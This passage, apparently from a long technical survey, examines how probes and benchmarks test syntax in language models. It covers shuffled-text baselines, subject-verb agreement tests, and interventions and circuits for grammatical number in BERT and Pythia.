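Researchers rarely use LSTMs now, but benchmarks that remain popular have the same weakness. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) wrote a simple rule for each of BLiMP's 67 sets of minimal pairs, using only the order and form of words. The rules chose the grammatical sentence 84.35% of the time and were perfect on 14 sets. On Zorro, a similar benchmark with an easier vocabulary, such rules scored 93.97% and were perfect on 14 of 23 sets. One Zorro set can be solved by choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the", and another by choosing the sentence that contains "more" or "fewer".

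They also trained 5-gram models on speech addressed to children, one on the words and one on their parts of speech. At least one of the two beat BabyBERTa, a neural model trained on the same text, on 11 of the 23 Zorro sets. BabyBERTa still averaged 78.9%, against 63.4% and 57.6% for the 5-gram models.

Comparing the rules with a language model's string probabilities is unfair, because the rules were written by a person who could see the answers, while the model was not trained on the test. But a linear probe is trained on labelled sentences. If its training and test sentences come from the same set, it can learn a rule about the third-last word by itself, provided that the hidden state carries that information. The rules may therefore be more informative about probes than about the models that Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wanted to question.

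### Models trained on shuffled text

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, built a much stronger baseline. They trained RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia after shuffling each sentence so that no word kept its original place. A model can still learn from such text which words occur together in a sentence, however far apart. In other versions, they shuffled intact chunks of two, three or four words. In the most extreme version, they drew words at random according to their frequency, so the words in a "sentence" were unrelated.

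After fine-tuning on ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, the fully shuffled model scored on average only 3.3 points below the natural-order model. Some of its performance came from the fine-tuning, which used intact sentences. On a task designed to require word order, recognising paraphrases among sentences that share most of their words, the fully shuffled model scored 89.7%. When Sinha and colleagues scrambled the fine-tuning sentences as well, it scored 73.3%.

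All the tests of grammar used intact sentences. The parsing probes link each word to the word it depends on, as "the" depends on "key" in "the key", and are scored on how many links are correct. The next four rows come from SentEval, a toolkit that includes the ten tasks of Conneau and colleagues. The last three rows use no probe. Instead, Sinha and colleagues hid a word and checked whether the model gave the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one. All scores are percentages.

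| Test | Natural order | Four-word chunks shuffled | Two-word chunks shuffled | Single words shuffled | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing, neural-network probe | 87.0 | 85.6 | 84.7 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Parsing, linear probe | 66.5 | 66.5 | 64.7 | 57.2 | 57.3 |
| Depth of parse tree | 36.0 | 40.1 | 41.4 | 40.2 | 32.5 |
| Main constituents | 78.3 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 70.9 | 61.5 |
| Bigram shift | 81.8 | 76.1 | 75.4 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
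| Number of the subject | 85.1 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 83.5 | 71.3 |
| Agreement, Wikipedia sentences | 91.2 | 66.9 | 61.3 | 59.0 | 65.4 |
| Agreement, nonce sentences | 68.7 | 69.5 | 60.2 | 68.1 | 60.9 |
| Constructed minimal pairs | 88.1 | 70.7 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 50.1 |

The parsing scores come from the Penn Treebank, a large collection of parsed sentences. The model trained on natural word order scored 7.6 points higher than the fully shuffled one with the neural-network probe and 9.3 points higher with the linear probe. But the model trained on random words reached 80.1, although its training text contained no information about which words belong together. Most of a parsing score must therefore come from the words themselves, their positions and what the probe learns from nearly 40,000 parsed sentences. When Sinha and colleagues replaced the probe with a full-strength parser, the differences disappeared.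 The parser scored 95.9 with the fully shuffled model and 95.4 with the natural-order one, presumably because it learned nearly everything it needed from its own training. Results on a second treebank were similar, except that the linear probe barely separated natural order (66.3) from random words (65.7, with large variation between runs).

SentEval classes three of its tasks as syntactic. The natural-order model did best on two of them, main constituents and bigram shift, but not on parse-tree depth. That may be because Sinha and colleagues probed only the last layer, whereas in BERT accuracy on tree depth had peaked at layer 6. The natural-order model's last layer was also much worse than the fully shuffled model's at identifying which words a sentence contains (31.8 against 64.0), a task unrelated to syntax.

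The bigram-shift scores are relevant to the earlier suspicion that the task mostly measures local predictability. Full shuffling lowers them by 23 points. Keeping two-word chunks whole reduces that loss by 17 points, even though the chunks are still in random order.

On the Wikipedia agreement test, by contrast, the natural-order model chose the right verb 91.2% of the time and the fully shuffled one 59.0%. Keeping four-word chunks intact raised this only to 66.9%. Every sentence in that test has at least one attractor, a noun between subject and verb, such as "cabinets" in "the key to the cabinets is". Sinha and colleagues counted any noun in that position, even one with the same number as the subject. On the constructed pairs, which cover agreement and a few other phenomena, the natural-order model led by at least 14 points.

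The exception is the nonce sentences, in which random words of the right kind replace the content words so that meaning doesn't help. Full shuffling barely changed the average there, but it would be rash to conclude much from that row because the average hides large differences between the test's three groups of sentences. In the group where the natural-order model did best, it scored 79.4% (before balancing for singular and plural verbs) and the fully shuffled model scored 53.7%. In the group where the natural-order model did worst, it scored 55.6% and the fully shuffled model scored 81.5%.

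Sinha and colleagues also found that both agreement datasets had more singular verbs than plural ones, which raises the score of a model that merely prefers singulars. On the original Wikipedia sentences with four attractors, the random-word model scored 76.3% although it gave the two verb forms almost the same probability. The scores in the table come from balanced versions of the datasets.

Sinha and colleagues concluded that tests of a model's own predictions catch syntactic failures that trained probes miss. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) later compared syntax probes with accuracy on BLiMP across many models and found that the probe scores do not explain the accuracy. But part of the contrast in the table may arise simply because a model trained on shuffled text learns to predict words in shuffled text, so intact sentences are unfamiliar to it. Training a probe can compensate for this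 unfamiliarity, which still affects the model's own predictions.

### How word order survived the shuffling

Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues replied in 2022 with *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*. Their main point is that Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before RoBERTa split the rarer ones into pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed together and in order. The Czech word "maluje" ("paints"), for example, might split into "ma" and "luje", and "luje" would still follow "ma" after shuffling. From thousands of such words, a model can learn that neighbouring positions belong together.

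RoBERTa represents each position by a list of numbers learned in training. Abdou and colleagues found that in the fully shuffled model, the lists for nearby positions were regularly related, much as in a normal model. Its tokens also tended to draw on their immediate neighbours, even in the first layer. To test whether information about order survived because words were shuffled before being split into tokens, they trained small models on text shuffled either before or after splitting. Shuffling before splitting left clearly more information about order.

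Some information survived even when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the pieces. One reason is that a random shuffle leaves some neighbouring words side by side in their original order by chance, most often in short sentences. Another is that short and long sentences use different words ("thank" is common in very short ones), so a word partly indicates how far away the end of the sentence is. The relations between positions vanished when the researchers drew words at random from one distribution for all sentences, but some returned when they used separate distributions for short and long sentences.

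They also trained linear probes to predict which of two words comes first in an intact sentence. With 10,000 training examples, the probe scored 80.4% on the natural-order model, 71.8% on the fully shuffled one and 50.2% on one without position information. They take this as evidence that the shuffled model has information about natural word order. This evidence is weaker than that from the small models because the input was intact and came with positions. A model could therefore pass by carrying each word's position through to its last layer, without knowing the usual order of English.

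Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, confirm that shuffling word pieces has a different effect from shuffling whole words. They trained models on shuffled parliamentary speeches in ten European languages. Text was harder to predict when they shuffled the pieces, especially in languages such as Finnish and Czech, whose words tend to split into more of them.

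A second worry about the shuffled RoBERTa models is that they might have learned to undo the shuffling. Sinha and colleagues had used the same random seed for every sentence, which could have given all sentences of the same length the same new order. When they varied the seeds in a further model, most scores hardly changed. Mayer Martins and colleagues deliberately used one fixed order for each sentence length, and the text was still considerably harder to predict when that order was irregular, though reversing the sentences made little difference.

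### Tasks that shuffled models fail

The second part of the reply by Abdou and colleagues was to fine-tune the same models on harder tasks. Some of the results, again in per cent:

| Task | Natural order | Single words shuffled | No positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (choosing a cause or effect) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a text) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| ReCoRD (filling a gap in a text) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
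| Winograd schemas (resolving a pronoun) | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| WinoGrande (a larger set of the same kind) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |

Shuffling caused only a small loss on COPA and one other task, as in the original experiments, but an average loss of 8.1 points on the other six. One Winograd schema reads "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". To know who "he" is, a reader has to know who did the explaining. The words without their order don't show this, because either man could explain a theory to the other. On these items the fully shuffled model did no better than the model without positions. ReCoRD and WinoGrande had also been filtered to remove items that a system could solve from superficial cues, which may be why shuffling lowered scores there.

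These tests measure understanding, so failing them shows that they require word order, but not necessarily syntax. The parsing results are more direct evidence of structure. When Abdou and colleagues sorted the links between words by length, the fully shuffled model came closest to the natural-order model on links between neighbouring words. This fits their account of what the shuffled model had learned.

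A recent result looks far worse for the shuffled model. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested it with another kind of parsing probe, which draws a tree by connecting words whose hidden states lie close together after a linear transformation. The probe recovered 9.3% of the links in the correct trees, against 81.5% for BERT. They infer that information about which words occur together does not yield parse trees.

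The score is puzzlingly low. A random tree over $n$ words contains any given link with probability $2/n$, so it would recover about 10% of the links in a 20-word sentence. The probe on the shuffled model did no better, even though many correct links join neighbouring words and Abdou and colleagues could recover word positions from the same model. The 57.2% from Sinha and colleagues, on the same treebank, came from a different kind of probe, so the two scores are not directly comparable. But a gap this wide suggests that the result depends heavily on the probe's design, or that something went wrong in one of the experiments.

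### What is a shuffled-text model a control for?

A model trained on shuffled text is a good control for whether a test requires training on normal word order. The probe for the subject's number doesn't require it, since training on fully shuffled text lowers the probe's score by less than two points.

Shuffling is a poor control for syntax alone because it removes both sentence structure and most n-gram statistics, so better results with natural word order could come from either. Models trained on shuffled chunks help to separate the two. Four-word chunks recover about three quarters of the loss on bigram shift but only a quarter of the loss on agreement across attractors. This suggests that agreement depends on more than short word sequences, but does not prove it, because the chunks preserve only some of the four-word sequences in normal text, and because one test uses a probe and the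 other uses the model's own predictions.

If the shuffled model does as well as the natural-order one, that doesn't show that both lack syntax. The shuffled model has learned some local order, and it can often guess the roles of words from their meanings. Given "chef", "fish" and "cooked", the chef probably cooked the fish. Sinha and colleagues make a related point about a model that reconstructs the most likely order of a set of words, noting that syntax concerns the actual order.

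A shuffled-text model also cannot show what a probe on an ordinary model has learned from its labelled sentences. Testing that requires a baseline that uses the same sentences, and an n-gram model or a few hand-written rules will often be enough. These baselines also need much less computing power than the RoBERTa models, each of which took up to three days to train on 64 graphics processors.

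## Why is subject-verb agreement a stronger test, and where can it fail?

In English, a present-tense verb has one form for a singular subject and another for a plural one. As in the sentence about the lost key, switching between the two forms can make a sentence ungrammatical without creating any unusual word pairs. The sentence's length and other words also stay the same.

The correct verb form depends on which noun is the subject, even when another noun (an "attractor") is next to the verb, as "cabinets" is in "the key to the cabinets is". Any number of words can come between a subject and its verb, so no n-gram model can cover every case. This is why linguists use agreement as evidence that people represent sentence structure. But a finite set of test sentences has other regularities, and a system can pass by relying on those instead of sentence structure.

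### From Wikipedia to nonsense sentences

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg introduced the modern version of the test in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016). They collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences, cut each one off just before a present-tense verb, and trained a small LSTM on 9% of them to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. Nobody had to label the sentences, because the original verb supplied the answer. The network was wrong in only 0.83% of test cases.

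They then trained a network on the nouns alone, without the other words that indicate structure. It was wrong in 4.2% of cases, so the sequence of nouns is enough to get about 95% right. The two networks differed much more when the last noun before the verb was an attractor. The noun-only network was wrong in 46.4% of these sentences, while the full network was wrong in 6.5% of those with singular subjects. With four attractors, the full network's error rate was 17.6%, and the noun-only networks' error rates were as high as 84%.

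The full network had learned from labelled examples of agreement. An LSTM of the same size, trained only to predict words, had an error rate of 32.6% on sentences with one attractor, and a far larger language model from Google had 28.5%. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words is not enough to learn agreement. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) contradicted this in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*. Their larger LSTM, also trained only to predict words, had an error rate of 3.0% with one attractor. When they ran the Google model again, its error rate was 8.0%.

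A model can also get agreement right from meaning. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it might choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To remove this help, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, created nonce sentences. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". They trained LSTMs to predict words in four languages and checked whether the correct form got the higher probability, always with at least three words between the two words that had to agree. These are the percentages correct:

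| System and sentences | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, original | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| LSTM, nonce | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| 5-gram model, original | 63.9 | 63.4 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| 5-gram model, nonce | 52.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 56.8 |

Italian speakers who took the same test scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonce ones. Their accuracy fell about as much as the LSTM's did, so a modest drop on nonce sentences is not a sign that a model lacks syntax.

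The average drop of 7 points in English is harder to interpret because it comes from only 41 original sentences and combines two constructions with opposite results. On nonce sentences, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7% when a clause separated the subject and verb, but rose from 67.5% to 82.5% for pairs of joined verbs, such as "presents" and "states". The rise was probably because some of the original sentences were ambiguous. For example, "If you have any questions or needs" is grammatical if "needs" is a noun.

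Other researchers wrote their own sentences, which lets a researcher decide in advance which shortcuts the test should rule out. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) used minimal pairs such as "The author laughs" and "The author laugh", and compared the probabilities of the whole sentences, not just the verbs.

### Which rules of thumb pass?

Suppose a system has no grammar and simply copies the number of one noun, either the last before the verb or the first in the sentence. The table crosses the numbers of two nouns in two constructions:

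| Words before the verb | Correct verb | Last-noun rule | First-noun rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer near the clerk | knows | right | right |
| The farmer near the clerks | knows | wrong | right |
| The farmers near the clerk | know | wrong | right |
| The farmers near the clerks | know | right | right |
| The clerk that the farmer | knows | right | right |
| The clerks that the farmer | knows | right | wrong |
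| The clerk that the farmers | know | right | wrong |
| The clerks that the farmers | know | right | right |

In the first four rows, the second noun is part of a prepositional phrase. The last-noun rule gets half of these sentences right, and the first-noun rule gets all of them right. So a test made only of such sentences can't show whether a model is using grammar or the first-noun rule, no matter how many attractors the test includes.

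The last four rows contain an object relative clause. The verb in "the clerks that the farmer knows" agrees with "farmer", so the last-noun rule is always right in these rows and the first-noun rule is right half the time. Across the whole table, each rule scores 75%, so only separate scores for the two constructions can show which rule a system is following.

A slightly longer rule does pass all eight. It copies the last noun if the sentence contains "that", and otherwise copies the first. But it fails on verbs that come after the relative clause. In "The clerks that the farmer knows are late", the form "are" depends on the first noun, even though the sentence contains "that". Counting verbs could fix the rule, but another construction would probably break the new version. As a test covers more constructions, the rules that pass it get longer, and eventually it becomes hard to say how they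 differ from a grammar.

Linzen and colleagues tested their number-predicting network on a similar contrast, using phrases such as "the toys of the boy" and "the toys that the boy", which differ in one function word. The network was right on all 40 phrases with "of" and on 37 of the 40 with "that". One of its 50 hidden units tracked whether the first noun was singular or plural, reset at "that", and then tracked the second noun. But on the longer phrase "the houses that the man from the office across the street", the network began with the correct prediction and lost it as more words came in. It had therefore learned something about how "that" affects agreement, but the effect faded with distance, which would not happen with a fully general rule.

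### How a corpus hides the failure

Sentences from ordinary text rarely separate these rules. Kuncoro and colleagues counted the attractors in the 1.2 million test sentences from the Wikipedia dataset and measured the error rates of LSTM language models of several sizes:

| Attractors | Share of sentences | Errors, 50 hidden units | Errors, 350 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
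| 1 | 4.3% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.77% | 15.7% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 0.17% | 26.1% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 34.65% | 13.8% |

A last-noun rule would get essentially all the sentences in the first row right and all the others wrong, and score about 95% overall. The average also obscures most of the difference between the two LSTMs. Weighted by the shares in the table, their overall error rates are about 2.8% and 1.4%, but their error rates on sentences with four attractors differ by 21 points.

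One remedy is to sort the test sentences by which simple rules get them right. *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?* (Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé, 2021) does this for a French construction in which a past participle agrees with an object that comes before it. In "les offres que les directeurs ont acceptées" ("the offers that the directors have accepted"), the participle "acceptées" is plural because "offres" is. Giving the participle the same number as the last noun before it was correct in 88.6% of about 68,500 sentences, probably because the subject of the relative clause is often a pronoun, which leaves the object as the last noun. This rule beat an LSTM language model (80.8%) and was not far behind a transformer (93.5%), the kind of network that most current language models use.

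Li and colleagues used four rules: copy the first noun, the last noun, the last word marked for number, or the majority of the words marked for number. They grouped the sentences by how many of the rules gave the correct answer. They also shuffled the words before the participle and ran the test again. All scores are percentages:

| Rules that give the correct answer | LSTM | Transformer | Transformer, words shuffled |
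|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 88.0 |
| 3 | 84.0 | 95.1 | 73.9 |
| 2 | 66.5 | 89.5 | 54.8 |
| 1 | 55.7 | 84.2 | 37.4 |
| 0 | 34.9 | 74.1 | 32.6 |

The transformer's 74.1% in the last row is much better evidence of syntax than its 93.5% overall, because none of the four rules can explain it and it drops sharply when the words are scrambled. A longer rule could still explain it. The LSTM seems to have relied largely on rules like these and on a preference for singular participles, which are more common in French. It got 96.4% of the singular participles right but only 51.6% of the plural ones.

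### Number probes and grammaticality probes

"Agreement probe" can refer to a number probe, which labels the subject singular or plural from a hidden state, or to a grammaticality probe, which labels the whole sentence grammatical or ungrammatical.

A probe for the subject's number can succeed by using simple cues. If it reads the hidden state of the subject itself, the "-s" on "keys" gives it the answer. If it reads the verb's hidden state and all the sentences are grammatical, the verb's form also gives the answer. Just before the verb, neither cue is available, but the number of the nearest noun is usually enough to predict the subject's. So it is unsurprising that Sinha and colleagues' model trained on shuffled text did almost as well as the normal one on the subject-number probe.

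Grammaticality depends on whether two numbers match, and a linear probe cannot work that out for itself. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a plural subject and $-1$ for a singular one, and let $v$ do the same for the verb. The sentence is grammatical when $s$ and $v$ are equal. Suppose the hidden state stores $s$ and $v$ separately, so that the probe can compute only $as+bv+c$. To score the two grammatical combinations above zero, it needs

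$$a+b+c>0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a-b+c>0$$

Adding these gives $c>0$. To score the two ungrammatical combinations below zero, it needs

$$a-b+c<0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a+b+c<0$$

which gives $c<0$, a contradiction. When all four combinations are equally common, logistic regression sets $a$ and $b$ to zero and the probe performs at chance. If a linear grammaticality probe does succeed on such a set, the model must already have compared the verb with something, which is more than a number probe can show. The model might have compared the verb with the wrong noun, and attractors test for that.

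The argument requires balanced data. Linzen and colleagues also trained a network to classify whole sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, after making half of them ungrammatical by switching the verb's number. In their corpus, 68% of subjects are singular, so about 68% of verbs are singular in the intact sentences but only about 32% in the altered ones. A network could therefore score 68% by labeling every sentence with a singular verb grammatical, without using the subject. Their network did far better, with an error rate of 2.5%, but this is still three times the error rate for predicting the verb's number, perhaps because classifying a sentence also requires identifying which verb to check.

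A system can fail an agreement test without failing at syntax. In "Rabaul-based Japanese aircraft make three dive-bombing attacks", the word "aircraft" can be singular or plural, and nothing before the verb shows which. The network of Linzen and colleagues also wrongly predicted a plural verb after "the ship that the player drives", possibly because it treated "drives" as a plural noun. An agreement test checks whether a system can find the subject and identify its number, and an error alone doesn't show which of these went wrong.

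### A probe trained only on attractors

A 2026 number probe by Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, whose work on when information becomes decodable was discussed earlier under selectivity, is meant to rule out shortcuts. They trained it on Pythia-410M, a model with published copies from many points in its training. The probe uses the hidden state of the last token before the verb to predict the verb's number. The data consist of 29,985 sentences from the Wikipedia dataset, which all contain one to four attractors and never use "is" or "are" as the verb. No sentence beginning appears in both the training and the test set.

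The control task's labels were tied to that same last token. Averaged over layers, selectivity rose fastest around step 297 of the model's 143,000 training steps. The probe's accuracy reached 93% after roughly 1,000 steps. The model's own accuracy on the agreement pairs in BLiMP rose fastest around step 1,414.

They also measured how well the last token predicts the label without any hidden state, by guessing the most common label for that token in the training sentences. This scored 84.7%, against 66.9% for always guessing plural. The score is surprisingly high for sentences chosen for their misleading nouns, probably because those nouns are so consistently misleading. If the nearest noun is always an attractor, the subject always has the opposite number, and a probe can succeed by learning to reverse the number of the nearest noun.

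The probe may therefore reach 93% without identifying the subject. The reversal trick works even when the last token is an adverb, if the adverb's hidden state encodes the number of the noun before it, so a probe could use the trick and still beat the 84.7% baseline. Selectivity doesn't rule this out, because a control probe has to memorise a random label for each token, whereas the trick needs only a general direction for singular and plural, which also works for nouns that weren't in the probe's training data. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues themselves warn that the directions a probe finds can reflect correlates of the label.

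Adding sentences in which the nearest noun has the same number as the subject, such as "the farmers near the clerks know", would fix this. If these were as common as sentences with attractors, for both singular and plural subjects, the nearest noun's number would not predict the verb's. Attractor-only data can be easy for a probe trained on them, even though they are hard for a language model that learned from ordinary text.

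### What an average conceals during training

In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) examined how agreement develops in small Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each size. Without using a probe, they checked whether a model gave the correct verb form a higher probability after beginnings such as "The athletes" and "The athletes near the bike", and they scored each combination of singular and plural nouns separately.

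The average score barely improved until between steps 256 and 512, then rose, more gradually in the smaller models. The separate scores show distinct phases. At first, the models preferred the more common verb form whatever the subject was. In their training text, "is" is 2.5 times as common as "are", so they were right on nearly all singular subjects and wrong on nearly all plural ones. For other verbs, the plural is more common ("know" is 12 times as common as "knows"), so the pattern reversed. The preference was much weaker for "stimulate", which is only about twice as common as "stimulates", the smallest plural-to-singular ratio of any verb in the test except "be".

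Next, the models began to match the verb to the nearest preceding noun. For "is" and "are", this happened between about steps 128 and 512. Accuracy rose sharply on plural subjects followed by another plural noun or by no noun. It fell just as sharply on singular subjects followed by a plural noun, which the models had been getting right by always choosing "is". After that, accuracy improved in all conditions.

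On the sentences with a second noun, a model scores 50% if it always chooses "is", and also if it always matches the verb to the last noun. It could switch from one rule to the other and get worse at some of these sentences without changing its average.

The way a model splits words into tokens also affects the results. Some singular verbs, such as "admires", take two tokens where the plural takes one, and the phases generally came later for these verbs. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that this is because the model has to look two tokens back to connect the singular ending with the noun. The scoring method can also decide the result. They scored each verb by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens, but when they averaged them instead, the two-token singular form scored higher every time after the early stages of training.

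The phase in which the models match the verb to the preceding noun may also explain why the agreement probe improved so early. The probe's selectivity rose fastest around step 297, when models of the same family were starting to choose between "is" and "are" this way. We would expect this timing if the probe was reading the nearest noun's number and reversing it. The evidence is weak because the probe's data exclude those two verbs. The model may also have represented the subject's number by then without yet using it to choose verbs. Distinguishing these explanations would require interventions on the hidden states.

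The last phase looks most like grammar, but Michaelov and Arnett tested attractors only in prepositional phrases. A model that switched from matching the verb to the last noun before it to matching the verb to the first noun in the sentence would also do better on sentences with an attractor, and no worse on the others. Testing the same models on the verb in "the clerks that the farmer knows" would show whether they had made this switch, because a model that matched the first noun would choose "know".

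## Does the model use the number information that a probe finds?

A probe can read a subject's number from a hidden state even if that information has no effect on the verb the model chooses. The hidden state of "keys" has to identify the word for many purposes, and identifying the word also reveals that it is plural. A layer may also copy the number to a token where no later layer reads it. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, call an encoding functional if the model relies on it for its predictions and spurious if it does not. To tell the two apart, researchers alter the number information in a hidden state and check whether the verb changes.

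### Correcting, erasing and reversing number

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, tried this on the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained. Their probes predicted the verb's number from the upper layer's memory with an average accuracy of 91% in sentences where the LSTM chose the right verb, but only 65% where it chose the wrong one. The difference appeared at the start, before any attractor. So they used the probes to adjust the LSTM's states just after the subject, and the LSTM then chose the right verb much more often. This improvement is good evidence that the LSTM uses the number information, because almost any large change to a hidden state can make a model worse.

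Lasri and colleagues erased number from BERT. They trained a linear probe with weights $\theta$, removed the part of each hidden state that lay along those weights,

$$h'=h-\frac{\theta\cdot h}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta$$

and repeated this with new probes until none could find the number. BERT then did worse at agreement. They also found that BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs, and that the number passes from a noun to its verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly by way of other tokens.

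Erasing number should leave a model guessing, with about half its verbs right. Reversing it should make nearly all of them wrong, which is harder to achieve by accident. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, used repeated probing to find eight directions $b_j$ in BERT's hidden states, and then computed

$$\tilde h=h-\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{8}\lambda_j b_j$$

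where $\lambda_j$ is how far $h$ extends along $b_j$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 erases the number and setting it to 2 gives its mirror image. When they changed every token in layer 8, BERT went from 91.7% of verbs right to 84.6% wrong. The change did not affect BERT's predictions of words other than nouns and verbs, whereas changes along random directions made those predictions far worse.

These figures come from $\alpha=5$, which moves each hidden state to the opposite side, four times as far out as it started. BERT may never produce such states by itself, though smaller values of $\alpha$ had the same kind of effect.

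Hao and Linzen also found that reversing the number on "author" alone, in the lower layers, was enough to make BERT choose "are" in "The author that the teachers admire is happy". The same change had no effect in "The author that admires the teachers is happy", because the form "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. Negative results therefore need careful interpretation, since the model may have the same information somewhere else.

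### Necessity and sufficiency on one pair of sentences

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's individual neurons and attention heads control agreement. A neuron is a single intermediate number that a layer computes for a token, and an attention head is a unit that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones.

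Take the beginnings "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The agreement gap is how strongly the model favours "is" over "are" after each of them:

$$G^{b}=\log\frac{p(\text{is}\mid\text{The key}\ldots)}{p(\text{are}\mid\text{The key}\ldots)},\qquad G^{s}=\log\frac{p(\text{is}\mid\text{The keys}\ldots)}{p(\text{are}\mid\text{The keys}\ldots)}$$

A model that gets both right has a positive $G^{b}$ and a negative $G^{s}$. To test whether a part is necessary, Yao and colleagues run the model on "The key to the cabinet" but set the part to its average value over many sentences, which contains no information about this particular subject. To test whether it is sufficient, they give it the value it has in "The keys to the cabinet". If the gaps after these changes are $G^{\text{avg}}$ and $G^{\text{swap}}$, then

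$$\text{necessity}=\frac{G^{b}-G^{\text{avg}}}{G^{b}},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{G^{b}-G^{\text{swap}}}{G^{b}-G^{s}}$$

In practice, they average the gaps over many pairs first. Here is the calculation for one pair with invented probabilities:

| Beginning | p(is) | p(are) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | 0.40 | 0.02 | 3.00 |
| The keys to the cabinet | 0.02 | 0.40 | −3.00 |
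| The key to the cabinet, part averaged | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| The key to the cabinet, part swapped | 0.03 | 0.30 | −2.30 |

Necessity is (3.00 − 0.69)/3.00, or 77%, and sufficiency is (3.00 + 2.30)/6.00, or 88%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the model loses its preference for "is" at a necessity of 100% but at a sufficiency of 50% when the two gaps are equally large, as they are here. Above 50% sufficiency, the model prefers "are". Calling the part "sufficient" doesn't mean that it could produce agreement alone, since the rest of the model is still running.

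### A circuit that changes while accuracy does not

Yao and colleagues applied these measures to pythia-1b, which has a billion parameters, and to ten training runs of pythia-410m. They looked for the circuit (the set of parts that handle agreement) using 400 pairs of sentence beginnings, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". They then tested it on 192 other pairs. A pair counted as correct only if the model preferred the right verb after both beginnings.

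At steps 256 and 512 of 143,000, the models preferred the singular verb whatever the subject was, so they all got less than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000, pythia-1b got 99.0% right and the median for pythia-410m was 96.9%. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues' number probe on pythia-410m had improved fastest around step 297, but the number information it found then did not yet determine which verb the model preferred in sentences like these.

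Accuracy then fell to 94.8% for pythia-1b and a median of 91.7% for pythia-410m. The remaining errors occurred in sentences with an attractor, which suggests the models sometimes matched the verb to the nearer noun. Yao and colleagues cannot explain why this became more common with training.

Meanwhile, the circuit went on changing. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject by their estimated effect on the gap and counted how many they needed to reach 50% on both measures. They also scored each attention head by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. These are the results for pythia-1b:

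| Training step | Neurons needed at the subject | Leading head | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | layer 15, head 7 | 49% |
| 5,000 | 83 | layer 15, head 7 | 51% |
| 8,000 | 42 | layer 15, head 7 | 43% |
| 18,000 | 21 | layer 13, head 7 | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | layer 13, head 7 | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | layer 13, head 7 | 67% |

The counts are estimates and don't fall steadily, but most of the decrease came after the model had learned agreement. In eight of the ten runs of pythia-410m, the count fell from between 345 and 766 neurons to between 6 and 58. In the other two runs, the model had sudden setbacks late in training and ended up relying on almost entirely different neurons than before. The leading head changed in six of the ten runs.

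Yao and colleagues identified, partly by hand, a core of 18 neurons and one attention head in the fully trained pythia-1b. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, where they are active for plural nouns and nearly inactive for singular nouns and other words. The head carries the number information to the last token before the verb, almost entirely along a single direction. The other eight neurons then adjust the probabilities of the verb forms. Oddly, five of them favour the wrong form, and replacing their activations with their averages widened the gap between the correct and wrong forms by about 25%.

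The core has a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. Intervening on the same head and every neuron in the relevant layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons as in the core, raised these only slightly, to 83% and 88%. The core is incomplete because it leaves out the first layer, where the model may first work out a noun's number, and because some number information also travels through another head and through the preposition.

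The size of a circuit also depends on how researchers look for it. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) searched GPT-2 Small for a circuit and needed 12 of its 144 attention heads for the simplest sentences but 125 for the most complex. Africa warns that the search may have missed heads that matter only in combination.

Yao and colleagues had found their core using sentences with prepositional phrases, so they tested it on other types:

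| Sentence type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
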